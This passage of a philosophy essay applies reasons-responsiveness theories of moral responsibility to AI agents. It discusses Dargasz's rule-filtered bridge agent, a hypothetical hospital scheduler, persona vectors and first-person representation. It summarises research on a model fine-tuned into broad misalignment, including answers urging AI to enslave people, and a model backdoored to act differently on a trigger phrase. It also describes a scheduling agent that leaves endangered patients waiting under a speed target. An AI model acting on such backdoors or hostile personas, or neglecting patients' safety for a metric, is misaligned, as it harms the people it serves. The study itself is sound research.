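In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of the agent. She replaced the duty to wait with a duty not to push anyone off the bridge, and separated prohibitions from moral tasks. A filter can enforce a prohibition by blocking moves, but a rescue needs its own strategy. When rescue is the binding obligation, her agent therefore hands control to a network trained only to rescue people. A second network handles deliveries, and a third estimates the risk that a move will push someone. The filter blocks a move if this estimate is above 0.8.

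The judge was a program that already contained both rules and the priority of rescue. The tests could therefore show whether the agent would learn a theory someone had written down, but not whether feedback from people would produce a good one.

The agent learned the theory. In 1,000 test runs on a map with one bridge, it delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone ended up in the water. It detected a conflict between its duties in 44 runs and pushed someone off the bridge 44 times. On a larger map with three bridges, it made 568 rescues in 577 runs in which someone ended up in the water, detected 40 conflicts, and pushed someone off a bridge 40 times.

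For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent by reward alone, with points for deliveries and rescues and a penalty for pushing. On the one-bridge map, it rescued someone in all 874 runs in which anyone ended up in the water, and it pushed nobody. When a person blocked the bridge, it waited one turn for them to move and still reached the swimmer in time.

Waiting a moment and then rescuing would have respected both duties, but the reason-based agent could not evaluate that option. It detected a conflict because its rescue network proposes only the fastest next move, and the module counts any other move as a failure to rescue.

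Dargasz replies that the reward-trained agent exploited peculiarities of one simulated world. It had learned how long people there take to drown, and it waited at the spot where someone always fell in. An agent in a real town could not count on either, and the judge that ranked rescue first did not know the drowning time. This is a good reason not to copy the reward-trained agent, but a weaker defence of pushing, because the judge also didn't know how likely a collision was to push someone into the water. It isn't obvious that an agent that knows neither fact should run into a person standing above deadly water.

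Dargasz then made both outcomes depend on chance and started the agent in the dilemma 1,000 times. A collision now pushed the person into the water about half the time. When a swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning on each turn, the agent made 761 successful rescues and pushed someone in 456 times. At 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450 times. It put rescue first in both cases because its rules do not include probabilities. Dargasz accepts that this is a limitation but sees an advantage in an agent whose priorities don't flip when a probability moves from 10% to 11%.

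### Priorities that never change

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) offers a way to assess such designs using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how reasons, values and obligations relate to one another in morality and other domains. The theory distinguishes an overall verdict, such as "this act is required", from the reasons that contribute to it. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you have to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you feel you should apologise.

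Knoks and Slavkovik favour systems that can explain their verdicts by the contributing reasons. They doubt that a single reward number can do this, because reasons come in different kinds and don't always add up like numbers. They do not discuss the bridge agent, but it does well by this standard. It can report that it had to rescue someone because she was drowning, and that the person on the bridge was a reason against the move but was outweighed. An agent trained on one combined reward can report only that the move had the highest expected score.

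Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose earlier method Dargasz used for her reward-trained agent, have also given agents several moral values, each with its own reward, in a fixed order of importance. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the importance of moral considerations depends on the situation. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner promise when she is drowning, but perhaps not when she wants another story. The same objection applies to the bridge agent, whose priorities are also fixed. Dargasz describes a version of Horty's logic in which reasons themselves set the priorities, but doesn't use it. With that version, an agent could have a rule that prioritizes not pushing if the person in the water is wearing a life jacket.

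The agent also ranks every moral duty above delivering its package. In one of Dargasz's simulations, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent takes the shortest route to them, even though a slightly longer one would let it deliver the package on the way and most people would probably excuse the detour.

Knoks and Slavkovik also propose a criterion for calling a learning agent's behaviour moral. There must be a separate moral reward function, and the behaviour must belong to a policy that is best, right or fitting by that standard. This is a useful check on loose talk about "ethical" agents, but it does not test for guidance control, because a policy could meet it even if nothing in the agent represented a reason. They set responsibility and blame aside as less relevant to designing such agents.

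### What the agent can recognise

Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview is easy to carry out on the bridge agent, because anyone can read its rules and see which facts triggered them. The rules also let one reason outweigh another, which the hospital's two-rule table does not.

But the rules don't give more weight to greater danger. The label D is the same whether one person is drowning or three, and B is the same whether one person or a crowd is on the bridge. An interviewer would find that the agent would push three people into the river to reach one. Programmers could add labels and rules for different numbers and degrees of danger, but they would have to think of each distinction themselves.

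In Dargasz's design, the reason the judge gives must be one of the facts already labelled in that state, so the judge can't make up for a missing label. If a child is hanging from the outside of the railing and no label covers this, the judge can see the reason but can't teach it to the agent. MedEthEx, the medical program with no input for unfairness, had the same kind of limitation. The simulation also supplies its labels without error. In a real town, a trained network would probably have to produce them from camera images, and engineers would have to test that network's receptivity as they would any other learned system's.

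### What the filter guarantees

Some of Dargasz's experiments show how little the learned policy itself may react to reasons. On a map with two bridges, she placed a person permanently on the left one, which was on the delivery network's shortest route. She trained that network without the filter and then switched the filter on. In 1,000 runs the agent pushed nobody, but it also delivered nothing, because the network kept selecting moves onto the left bridge and the filter kept blocking them.

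Dargasz then trained the delivery network again with the filter on. It learned to take the right bridge, and the agent delivered all 1,000 packages without pushing anyone. However, the network had learned a route that did not depend on where the person was. When she moved the person to the right bridge, the network still chose that bridge. The network that estimates risk had not learned to predict a person there, so the filter did not stop the agent, which pushed someone 438 times in 1,000 runs. With a retrained risk network the pushes stopped, but the delivery network still headed for the right bridge, and only 586 packages arrived.

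The 438 pushes also show that an agent can act badly even with good rules. The agent's rules still prohibited pushing, and no duty to rescue conflicted with them, so the failure occurred between the obligation and the action.

Similarly, after Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent made only 99 rescues in the 396 runs in which someone was in the water, because its rescue network tended to steer it to the old place. In Fischer's terms, the agent chose well but did not carry out its choice. The reward-trained agent did worse, with 61 rescues in 791 runs.

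Whether the agent as a whole reacts to reasons depends on whether the filter and the networks form one mechanism. If they do, the agent often reacts to reasons, because a person on the bridge changes what it does whenever the risk network works. If the mechanism is just the delivery network, the agent does not react to reasons. This may be harder to decide for later designs. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which also uses Horty's logic, treats both the whole system and each of its modules as agents.

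Dargasz thinks training on more varied maps could have prepared the networks for changes like these. A delivery network trained this way might avoid people wherever they stood, even with the filter off. But it is rewarded only for delivering packages, so it might have learned to treat a person on the bridge as just a blocked road. Engineers could check whether it treats people differently from crates by training it on maps where the filter also blocks bridges with a crate on them. They would then switch the filter off and see whether the network crosses when a crate is in the way but still waits for a person.

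## Which part of an AI system counts as the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza's test considers only scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates as in the actual case, so anyone applying it to the agent on the bridge must first decide whether the agent's filter is part of the mechanism.

According to Cyr and Tognazzini, Fischer and Ravizza wanted responsibility to depend on a capacity to respond to reasons but not on the agent's ability to do otherwise, so they assigned the capacity to the mechanism rather than the agent. This restriction also makes the test for reasons-responsiveness harder to pass. A sleepwalker would respond to reasons if he woke up, but that doesn't show that the process now moving him does.

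### Why there is no general criterion

The philosopher Michael Bratman asked how Fischer and Ravizza tell one mechanism from another. He discussed the case of Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists secretly implant a very strong urge to hit a friend. Fischer and Ravizza want to say that a "manipulation mechanism" produces the blow. Bratman pointed out that they can't define this mechanism as the workings of the urge itself, or as the history of its implantation.

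Fischer and Ravizza reply that they have no worked-out theory of how to distinguish mechanisms. They divide them in ways that seem natural, try to be consistent, and ask readers to judge the whole account by how well it handles hard cases. They think it is clear enough that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs or manipulates the processing electronically. According to Taylor, they presuppose in their 1998 book that every act has an "intuitively natural mechanism".

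This is good enough for Sally, because any sensible division will separate her steering from the instructor's. It helps much less with a computer, because all of its processing is electronic, developers shaped all of its weights, and we have no long-standing habit of dividing its workings into natural kinds.

One option is to count only what is internal to the agent as part of the mechanism. Yishai Cohen suggests that a mechanism's responsiveness depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings. Cyr and Tognazzini grant this for the sake of argument, but note that Cohen supports it with a single example of an irrelevant external fact, the distance to a post office. For a person, the skin is a rough boundary. For the hospital's scheduling agent, the standing instructions are outside the model but inside the product the hospital bought, so applying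 the principle requires first deciding whether the agent is the model or the whole product.

### Too fine and too broad

In a 2001 review, McKenna objected that if a mechanism is defined by its smallest physical properties, nobody can hold it fixed while the reasons change, because noticing a different reason would alter some of those properties. Taylor answers that responsiveness to reasons is a large-scale property, which a description of individual neurons would leave out. That seems right, but it leaves open which large-scale description to use.

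With a program, we can state the difficulty exactly. Write the agent's action as

a = f(w, p, x, r)

where w stands for the weights, p for the standing instructions, x for the patient's file, r for the random draw, and f for the calculation that combines them. If we fix all four, the action is the same every time. The patient's danger enters through x, so we can't even ask what the agent would have done about a greater danger. On this reading no system could be responsive to reasons, however good its judgement.

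Now suppose we fix only f, the network's general design, and let everything else vary. A network with random weights would then pass, because training could have given it weights that make it treat danger properly. The mechanism must therefore let x vary and hold at least some of the rest fixed.

McKenna returned to the problem in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013) with the example of a camera that has a separate system for each kind of light. If we hold fixed only the system that took a particular photograph, the camera isn't sensitive to different kinds of light. If we include all the systems, we have more or less described the whole camera, and the distinction between an agent and its mechanism disappears. This wouldn't be a serious problem in Sally's case, since even a mechanism as broad as Sally herself leaves out the instructor. It is more serious for an AI agent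 because people disagree about what the whole agent includes.

### One decision, six candidates

In the hospital example, the agent moved 90 of 100 patients in danger to earlier appointments, but only 2 of 100 when its standing instructions set a target for appointments filled per hour. Suppose that, with the target in place, it leaves a patient waiting who has a 50% risk of permanent harm, and that raising the risk or rewording the file makes no difference.

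Suppose also that the scaffold now includes a short script that reads the agent's notes and moves any patient whose recorded risk is 95% or more. In this case, the script ran but moved no one.

| What the engineers hold fixed | What happens when the danger varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The single computation, including the file | The danger can't vary | Not responsive |
| An internal feature that tracks danger | The feature gets stronger, but it selects no action | At most receptive |
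| The character the developers trained | Depends on whether the target changes the character | Undecided |
| The weights alone | The agent moves 90 of 100 when there is no target | Moderately responsive |
| The weights, instructions and sampling rule | The agent moves 2 of 100, in danger or not | Receptive but not reactive |
| The whole scaffold | The script moves anyone at 95% or more | Moderately responsive |

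The same decision passes or fails depending on where we draw the line, and nobody has disputed any fact about the hospital's system.

If we treat the weights alone as the mechanism, they count as reasons-responsive too easily. A capable model can play almost any role, so its weights will usually produce excellent decisions under some set of instructions. Taylor makes a similar complaint about R. Jay Wallace's theory, which bases responsibility on a person's general powers. Someone under hypnosis still has those powers, although he isn't using them, so it is hard to explain on Wallace's theory why he is not responsible. Taylor treats a mechanism as a particular exercise of a general power. On that view, the weights give the agent a power to respond to danger, and we should assess how the agent exercises that power under the target. But Taylor doesn't specify how much of the actual situation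 belongs to that exercise.

The verdict for the whole scaffold is also odd because the model would have made the same decision without the script, and it is hard to see how a script that did nothing could give the model more control over that decision. This oddity comes partly from Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". On that view, if one part of a broad mechanism reacts to a single reason, the whole counts as able to react to any reason, even if the part that made the decision never reacts.

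That makes the weights with the instructions and sampling rule look like the best choice. The engineers should fix the rule for making random draws but not the number drawn, because fixing both would make the mechanism the single computation again. However, the same choice is awkward when applied to people. Suppose an official would never disobey his superior, whatever the cost to anyone else. If each order he receives becomes part of his mechanism, he is unresponsive to reasons whenever he obeys one, and his obedience excuses him. We normally treat an order as something he takes into account, and blame him for giving it so much weight.

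### Does a new prompt make a new mechanism?

Some prompts resemble a hospital memo about speed, which is an input to a human clerk's reasoning, while others resemble hypnosis that changes how he reasons by leaving him indifferent to patients. It would therefore be a mistake to classify all prompts as inputs or all of them as part of the mechanism.

A reasonable test is whether the instruction is weighed against other considerations or changes how the system weighs all of them. If the agent gives up the speed target as the danger rises, it is treating the target as one reason among others. If nothing outweighs the target, and the agent also becomes careless about matters unrelated to speed, the instruction has probably changed the mechanism. Nothing outweighs the target for the invented agent, but the engineers would have to give it other work to find out whether it has also become careless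 about unrelated matters.

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, offers a more direct check. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues instructed a model to show a trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up, and separately instructed it to avoid that trait. They recorded the model's internal activity as it answered the same questions under both sets of instructions, then subtracted the average for avoiding the trait from the average for showing it. The difference is a direction in the network's activity, which they call a persona vector. Adding the vector while the model was writing strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

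The researchers worked with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how far the model's activity lay along a trait's vector at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This measurement predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.83. The engineers at the hospital could use the same method to check whether the target makes their model more callous in general, including on questions unrelated to appointments. If it does, there is some reason to say that a different character made the decision.

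Most of the correlation, however, came from differences between prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged the trait. It was weaker among prompts of the same type, and a speed target is a subtle prompt. Someone also has to name the trait before the method can be used, so it can't be used to discover how many characters a model has. Finally, movement along a vector is a matter of degree, so no point on it clearly separates one mechanism from another.

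### Steering from outside

Adding a vector while a model runs is close to an example philosophers have long debated. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who press a button just before Professor Plum starts to deliberate, strengthening his self-interested reasoning enough to guarantee that he decides to kill Ms White. Pereboom says Plum satisfies Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness condition but isn't responsible. He then argues, through a series of intermediate cases, that an ordinary person in a deterministic world isn't responsible either.

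In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) rejects the comparison because manipulation affects which causal process occurs. He draws on Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and decides to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The person's body does what she intended, but only because someone else chose to make it do so. Buckareff thinks the movement isn't her intentional action at all, because it was caused through another agent's intentions, and that direct manipulation of Plum has the same defect. Ordinary deterministic causes don't pass through anyone's intentions in this way.

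If he is right, steering experiments can't show whether the hospital's agent is responsive to reasons. An engineer who adds a vector to make the agent move a particular patient has started a different process, and its result doesn't show what the unsteered process could have done. The argument is weaker if the hospital permanently adds the same vector to every run, because then nobody is deciding what happens to this patient. That looks more like Pereboom's second case, in which scientists program Plum from the start and then leave him alone. A prompt differs from both, since the person who writes it usually can't guarantee the decision.

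### Training, routing and filters

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights but only sometimes creates a new mechanism. It can do so even when the training looks narrow. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were hostile or otherwise badly misaligned, such as recommendations that AI enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

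The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in each example asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the same sort of training produced almost no misaligned answers. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a feature associated with morally dubious characters had become more active in models that had undergone training of this kind. They could make misaligned answers more or less common by strengthening or weakening that feature. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

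Fischer and Ravizza's comparison with implanted inputs fits these cases well, because the training changed how the model reasoned about topics that the examples never mentioned. If the hospital fine-tuned its agent only to read a new referral form, and the agent's decisions about danger stayed the same, there would be little reason to call the mechanism new, even though many of the weights would have changed slightly.

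The same weights do not guarantee the same mechanism either. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Fewer than 0.1% of its answers were misaligned without the phrase, but with it the rate was higher than in the version trained without a trigger. The same weights produced two very different patterns of conduct, depending on a few characters in the prompt. It would be a mistake to credit the misaligned pattern with the good judgement shown in the other.

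These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The rates may be quite different in newer models, but one clear case is enough to support the point about individuation.

Many recent models also divide their work among expert subnetworks. A small component, the router, sends each piece of text to a few of them. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process any given piece. This raises the same problem as McKenna's camera example. If the engineers hold fixed the exact experts that processed the original file, they exclude most of the ways the model could respond to a different file.

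*Mixtral of Experts* reports no division of subjects among the model's experts. The model used them in very similar proportions for biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and the choice seemed to depend more on grammar than on topic. If each expert had its own subject, as the name suggests, a change of experts might be like handing the file to a different doctor. But for a model like Mixtral, the natural mechanism includes the router and all the experts. In an earlier example, the hospital's scaffold sends files that describe certain harm to a second model. That example is different because a separately trained system takes over a recognisable kind of case.

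Similarly, if a safety filter only checks finished outputs and blocks a few, the model's choice can differ from the system's action, so engineers should assess both. A blocked command shows that the system can refrain from something, but not that the model can. If developers trained the model with the filter on, the filter also shaped the habits stored in the model's weights, as it did when Dargasz's delivery network learned to take the other bridge. But the filter is not part of a later decision made with it switched off.

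### Has anyone found the right unit?

Researchers can sometimes identify the part of a network that performs a particular task. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the end.

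A circuit like this is a mechanism in the engineer's sense, but it is too small to be one in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because it can't recognise that one reason is stronger than another. Its boundary is also less definite than a count of 26 heads would imply. When the researchers disabled the heads that copied the name, other heads took over much of the copying, so which heads belong to the circuit depends partly on which ones are disabled.

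Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) study verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. These states matter for Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview because an agent's answers are better evidence of what it recognises if they draw on the states that guide its decisions. But whether an agent can report a state doesn't determine whether that state is part of the mechanism. A person can report a headache that doesn't affect her decision, which may depend partly on habits she can't describe.

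A persona comes closest to what the theory requires. It is more specific than the weights, which can support many characters, and more stable than a single computation. It also affects how a model treats many different considerations, much as kindness or cruelty affects how a person deliberates. However, the vectors and features that researchers have found only influence decisions. The network, under that influence, weighs considerations such as the danger to a patient and produces the decision. To serve as the mechanism, a persona would have to be the whole pattern of processing that persists across many files, and nobody has yet shown how to tell when two runs share that pattern.

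Until someone does, the most defensible practice is to hold fixed the model's weights, the sampling rule and any instruction that changes how the agent weighs considerations in general, and to vary everything else. Under this practice, the speed target is part of the mechanism only if it affects more than scheduling. If it affects only scheduling, the agent's conduct without the target can be used as evidence about the mechanism, and the agent's position is like the obedient official's.

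### Testing the agent as a whole

McKenna would rather drop mechanisms and require the agent to be responsive to reasons. He argues that an agent can be responsive even when a standby intervener removes the alternatives. Carl Ginet similarly proposes that we consider "the agent as he actually was", with all the dispositions he had before any intervention. Sally as she actually was would have braked for a child, and the instructor would have changed her dispositions only by stepping in.

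Fischer calls this suggestion subtle but worries that the old problem will return. To use the suggestion, we would need to separate Ginet's actual agent from the same person under other circumstances, which requires saying what kind of thing "the agent as he actually is" refers to.

The worry seems exaggerated when applied to people. We could identify individual people long before anyone proposed a theory of responsibility, and we rarely disagree about what is part of a person and what isn't. The agent-based view also easily handles the camera and expert subnetworks, since it doesn't matter which internal system handles a case as long as they all belong to the same agent.

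Fischer's worry does apply to the hospital's system, however. If the agent is the model, it responds to danger, because it moves 90 out of 100 patients when the target is absent. If the agent is the model with the hospital's instructions, it doesn't. If the agent is the whole product, it does, because of the script. These verdicts are the same as those we reached for the mechanism. Thousands of organisations may also be using the same weights at once, and it isn't clear whether that makes one agent or thousands.

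Wallace objects that Fischer and Ravizza, by focusing on mechanisms, lose sight of the person who is responsible. With language models, it is not obvious that there is such a person. McKenna's proposal would work better for a system with one body, one continuous memory and one set of aims, such as a robot that learns as it operates and never runs as more than one copy.

### Sartorio and the causes that are missing

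Carolina Sartorio offers a more radical alternative. If responsibility depends on how an action actually came about, she thinks we should explain responsibility entirely by the action's actual causes. She counts the absence of reasons to do otherwise among those causes. Sally turns right because she wants to, and also because there is no child in the road. Someone who would have turned right even if a child were there might have the same desire, but the absence of a child would not be among the causes of his turn.

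The view depends on several claims about causation, which she defends in *Causation and Free Will*. Absences can be causes. Causes make a difference to their effects, but in a weak enough sense that an effect might have happened even without its cause. Whether one thing causes another can depend on the surroundings. Causation also isn't transitive, so A need not cause C even if A causes B and B causes C.

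The weaker sense of making a difference matters because some causes have backups. The attention heads that copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence helped cause the answer, even though other heads would have done much of the copying without them. Similarly, the empty road can help cause Sally's right turn, even though the instructor would have steered the car right anyway.

Suppose the hospital's agent schedules two patients who are in no danger, the first without the speed target in its instructions and the second with it. It keeps both in booking order. Without the target, the absence of danger is one cause of the decision, because the agent was set to move anyone in danger ahead. With the target, danger would have made no difference, so its absence caused nothing. The agent was therefore sensitive to danger only in the first decision, even though it did the same thing in both.

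This way of putting it has an advantage over the mechanism view. The engineers don't have to decide whether the target belongs to the mechanism. It was there when the agent made the second decision, so it stays there when they ask what caused that decision. How the agent behaves under other instructions is beside the point, as is the script, unless it contributed to what happened. (The obedient official is still a problem, because a patient's danger makes no difference to him either once he has an order.)

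The reruns remain useful on this view, though their role changes. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* considers the objection that if only the actual sequence matters, facts about other scenarios should be irrelevant. Its answer uses David Lewis's idea that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. What an agent would have done in other circumstances gives us such information. Similarly, Cyr and Tognazzini say on Fischer and Ravizza's behalf that facts about other scenarios follow from a mechanism's responsiveness but don't make it responsive.

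In AI systems, too many absences count as causes of a decision. The hospital's two-rule table keeps a patient in booking order partly because her note doesn't contain the code RED. A language model's decision may have thousands of such causes. For example, the file didn't contain a forged order from the director, or an odd string of characters that would have disrupted the network. Most of these absences have nothing to do with reasons. Sartorio can require that the reasons and absences among the causes form an understandable pattern, but someone then has to judge which patterns are understandable, much as Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer does.

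Moya Espí, in *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals*, finds it highly contentious that absences cause anything. He also argues that sensitivity to reasons seems to rest on properties and structures that are not causes. In the hospital's agent, for example, the absence of danger in a file can affect a decision only because the network has a certain structure. Training produced that structure, and a line in the instructions can apparently disable it. Sartorio (2018) deliberately leaves open what the facts about causes depend on, and allows that they might depend on facts about abilities. If they do, the engineers will still want to know whether the weights, the instructed model or the whole product has the ability.

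## Whether an AI system can take responsibility for its mechanism

Even if we knew what counts as an AI system's mechanism, guidance control would also require the mechanism to be the system's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. The phrase may suggest a public announcement, as when a minister takes responsibility for a failed policy, but they mean a change in how someone sees herself. It has three parts:

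- She sees herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, because of how she makes those choices.
- She bases both of these views on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Children usually come to meet these conditions through what Fischer calls a gradual process of moral education. A small girl learns that the cat yelps when she pulls its tail and purrs when she strokes it. Her parents scold her for pulling and praise her for stroking, perhaps before she deserves either. At first the scolding is only something unpleasant that happens to her. Later she sees it as a fair response to what she did, and by then she has plenty of evidence that her choices make a difference and that other people react to them.

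A person takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism rather than for each separate act. Once her ordinary practical reasoning is her own, so are the decisions it produces thirty years later, including ones nobody could have foreseen when she was six. She doesn't need to understand how the reasoning works, since people owned their reasoning long before neuroscience existed. Fischer and Ravizza want a way of distinguishing mechanisms that doesn't require an agent to know all about their inner workings or the origins of their inputs.

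### Why the past matters

In *Taking Responsibility*, the online edition of a chapter from their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) argue that a responsible agent must already have taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces her action. A complete description of her at the moment she acts would therefore not be enough to establish whether she is responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza support this partly with cases of drunkenness. Suppose two drivers are equally unable to respond to reasons, but one chose to drink and someone spiked the other's lemonade. We blame only the first driver, because of how he got into that state. Bratman objected that such cases show only that history matters when responsiveness is missing. They concede that the cases don't settle the matter, but think it would be odd for history to matter only then.

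Fischer and Ravizza also argue from a case of manipulation. Mary has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants new preferences that make her strongly opposed to it. The new preferences respond to reasons, since she would support it again if she saw good reason to. But Fischer and Ravizza think she isn't responsible for acting on them, at least at first, because she has not made them her own. Bratman is less sure about cases like this, and suspects that the surgeon may have created a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza admit that intuitions about manipulation are unstable.

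They also allow that Mary could become responsible later, perhaps soon after the operation, by finding out about it and accepting her new preferences. This matters for AI because developers put most of a system's dispositions in place before it can accept or reject them. If Mary can come to own preferences a surgeon gave her, then getting dispositions from someone else doesn't rule out owning them. A critic could still say that design is too much like manipulation for the system to own anything it produces. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that people aren't the ultimate source of their decisions either, and that some learning systems have enough leeway from their designers.

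Copying makes it harder to say whether a model has taken responsibility for its mechanism. Suppose a model comes to meet the three conditions during training, and the hospital then runs fifty copies of the finished weights, none of which went through the training. The historical view implies that if an exact duplicate of a forty-year-old woman came together by chance this morning, she wouldn't yet own her reasoning, even if she seemed to remember her childhood. The copied weights have a better claim than the duplicate, because their dispositions result from training and not from chance. Fischer and Ravizza had no reason to say whether inheriting dispositions in this way is enough. If a model instead comes to meet the conditions during a conversation, the result is lost when the conversation ends, unless the scaffold stores it or the developers train on it.

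### Two robots that know the same facts

The hospital's agent can represent the effects of its choices, such as that giving one patient an earlier appointment will make another wait until Friday. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no difficulty here, since existing systems already predict the consequences of buying or selling shares. The difficulty is that an agent could represent that the scheduling agent made a patient wait without representing that it did so itself.

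Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller illustrate the gap with the example of Marta. The authorities distribute a substance that changes the colour of a person's nose if she has COVID-19. Marta takes it, looks in the mirror, sees no change because of a trick of the light, and goes out to the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she still lacks the thought "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19". Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that she isn't responsible for going out infected, even though she now knows that Marta is doing so and believes it is wrong for anyone to do it.

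A thought experiment adapted from an argument of David Lewis's involves two robots, C3PO and R2D2, in the same surroundings. One names events out loud while the other beeps. Both know every fact that could be stated in the third person, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. Yet neither can deduce from these facts which robot it is. Giving C3PO a unique tag wouldn't help, because it could know that the robot with that tag is talking and still not know "I am talking".

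C3PO lacks first-person representations, which philosophers also call *de se* representations. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think responsible agents need them, and suspect that their absence is the main reason people are reluctant to hold machines responsible. Some philosophers explain first-person representation by appeal to conscious experience. If they are right, we can't tell whether a machine could be responsible until we know what it takes for a machine to be conscious. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider this explanation controversial because it explains something mysterious by something even more mysterious. Sebastián's own theory appeals to self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions of their own existence, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. They also mention philosophers who deny that first-person representation is a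 special kind of representation.

A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, could suggest that C3PO decide to stop talking and observe which robot goes quiet. The obvious objection is that C3PO learns nothing from the silence unless it already knows that the decision was its own. But the functionalist can say that this knowledge consists in how the decision is connected to everything else. The decision controls one particular voice, and the system that made the decision receives the results. If C3PO registers that it is talking too loudly and lowers its volume without first looking up which robot it is, it has used the information in a first-person way. This also fits Marta, who hears the shout and doesn't turn round and go home.

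The functionalist reply gives engineers something to test, though it doesn't prove that first-person thought is nothing more than a functional role. Suppose the hospital's instructions tell one copy of the agent that it is "scheduler 7", and a log shows that scheduler 7 put a patient on the wrong list. If the agent corrects the entry and checks its other bookings for the same mistake, it is doing more than storing a name. The engineers could then tell it, falsely, that it is scheduler 8. If it apologises for scheduler 8's errors and ignores the ones it has just made, it is relying entirely on the label to identify itself. If it notices that its own commands are appearing in the log under another name, it has a much better claim to know which agent it is.

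All fifty copies share the mechanism, so an agent that owns it should also care about what the others do. If scheduler 8 put its patient on the wrong list because of the way they both weigh evidence, the agent has learned something about its own mechanism, even though it would be right to deny that it made the mistake itself.

### Keshet on commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't own what they do. The part of his argument that concerns ownership is as follows:

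1. Moral responsibility requires agency that involves commitments.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself.
3. Language models have neither.
4. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about the temperature of the room, but Keshet says that it has this meaning only because people interpret it. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, because her thought has meaning for her. Commitment builds on intentionality of this second kind. A person who intends to keep a promise understands the future action as something she is committed to, and can later recognise a failure to do it and admit that failure as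 hers. In Keshet's view, a language model has no standpoint from which to do any of this, and its outputs are computations that involve neither self-reference nor ownership.

He replies to the functionalist's objection by arguing that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. That is true, and a large enough rule table would be an example. But functionalists normally also care about what happens between input and output. On Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's account, to believe something is to be able to draw inferences from it, to be disposed to report it sincerely and to let it guide what one does. None of this follows from outward behaviour alone or obviously requires an outside interpreter.

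Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of meaning, which holds that an internal state represents something when it corresponds to a condition in the world and the system uses this correspondence to do its task. The task must be one that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. If training preserved an internal state of a hospital's scheduling agent because it tracked danger and helped the agent schedule patients safely, then on Shea's view the state represents danger whether or not a nurse interprets it. The state can also misrepresent, by occurring when a patient is safe.

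Keshet's case against language models relies heavily on how they learn to predict text. He writes that training conditions a model on the correct earlier words and not on its own output. This describes the first stage of training, but developers also reward models for their own answers, which is roughly the kind of feedback Shea has in mind. Keshet could reply that the rewards come from other people's purposes, but this is also largely true of the rewards a child receives.

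Keshet's argument about commitment is stronger, because a system could have beliefs and still commit itself to nothing. In his example, a model asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another, and has no capacity to reconcile the two or treat either as authoritative. Researchers could check this by showing the model both answers. If it agrees with whoever is pressing it, Keshet's description is accurate. If it defends one answer, gives up the other for a reason, and then acts accordingly when it would be easier not to, it has at least some of what he means by commitment. The commitment might not outlast the conversation, but some commitments, such as a promise to finish a job by noon, only need to last a short time.

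Keshet also says that his view is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's, and that language models also fail their test because statistical correlations govern what the models do. But a description of a person's neurons wouldn't include reasons or commitments either. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network's statistics amount to responding to reasons and whether the network treats anything as a commitment.

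### Accepting blame

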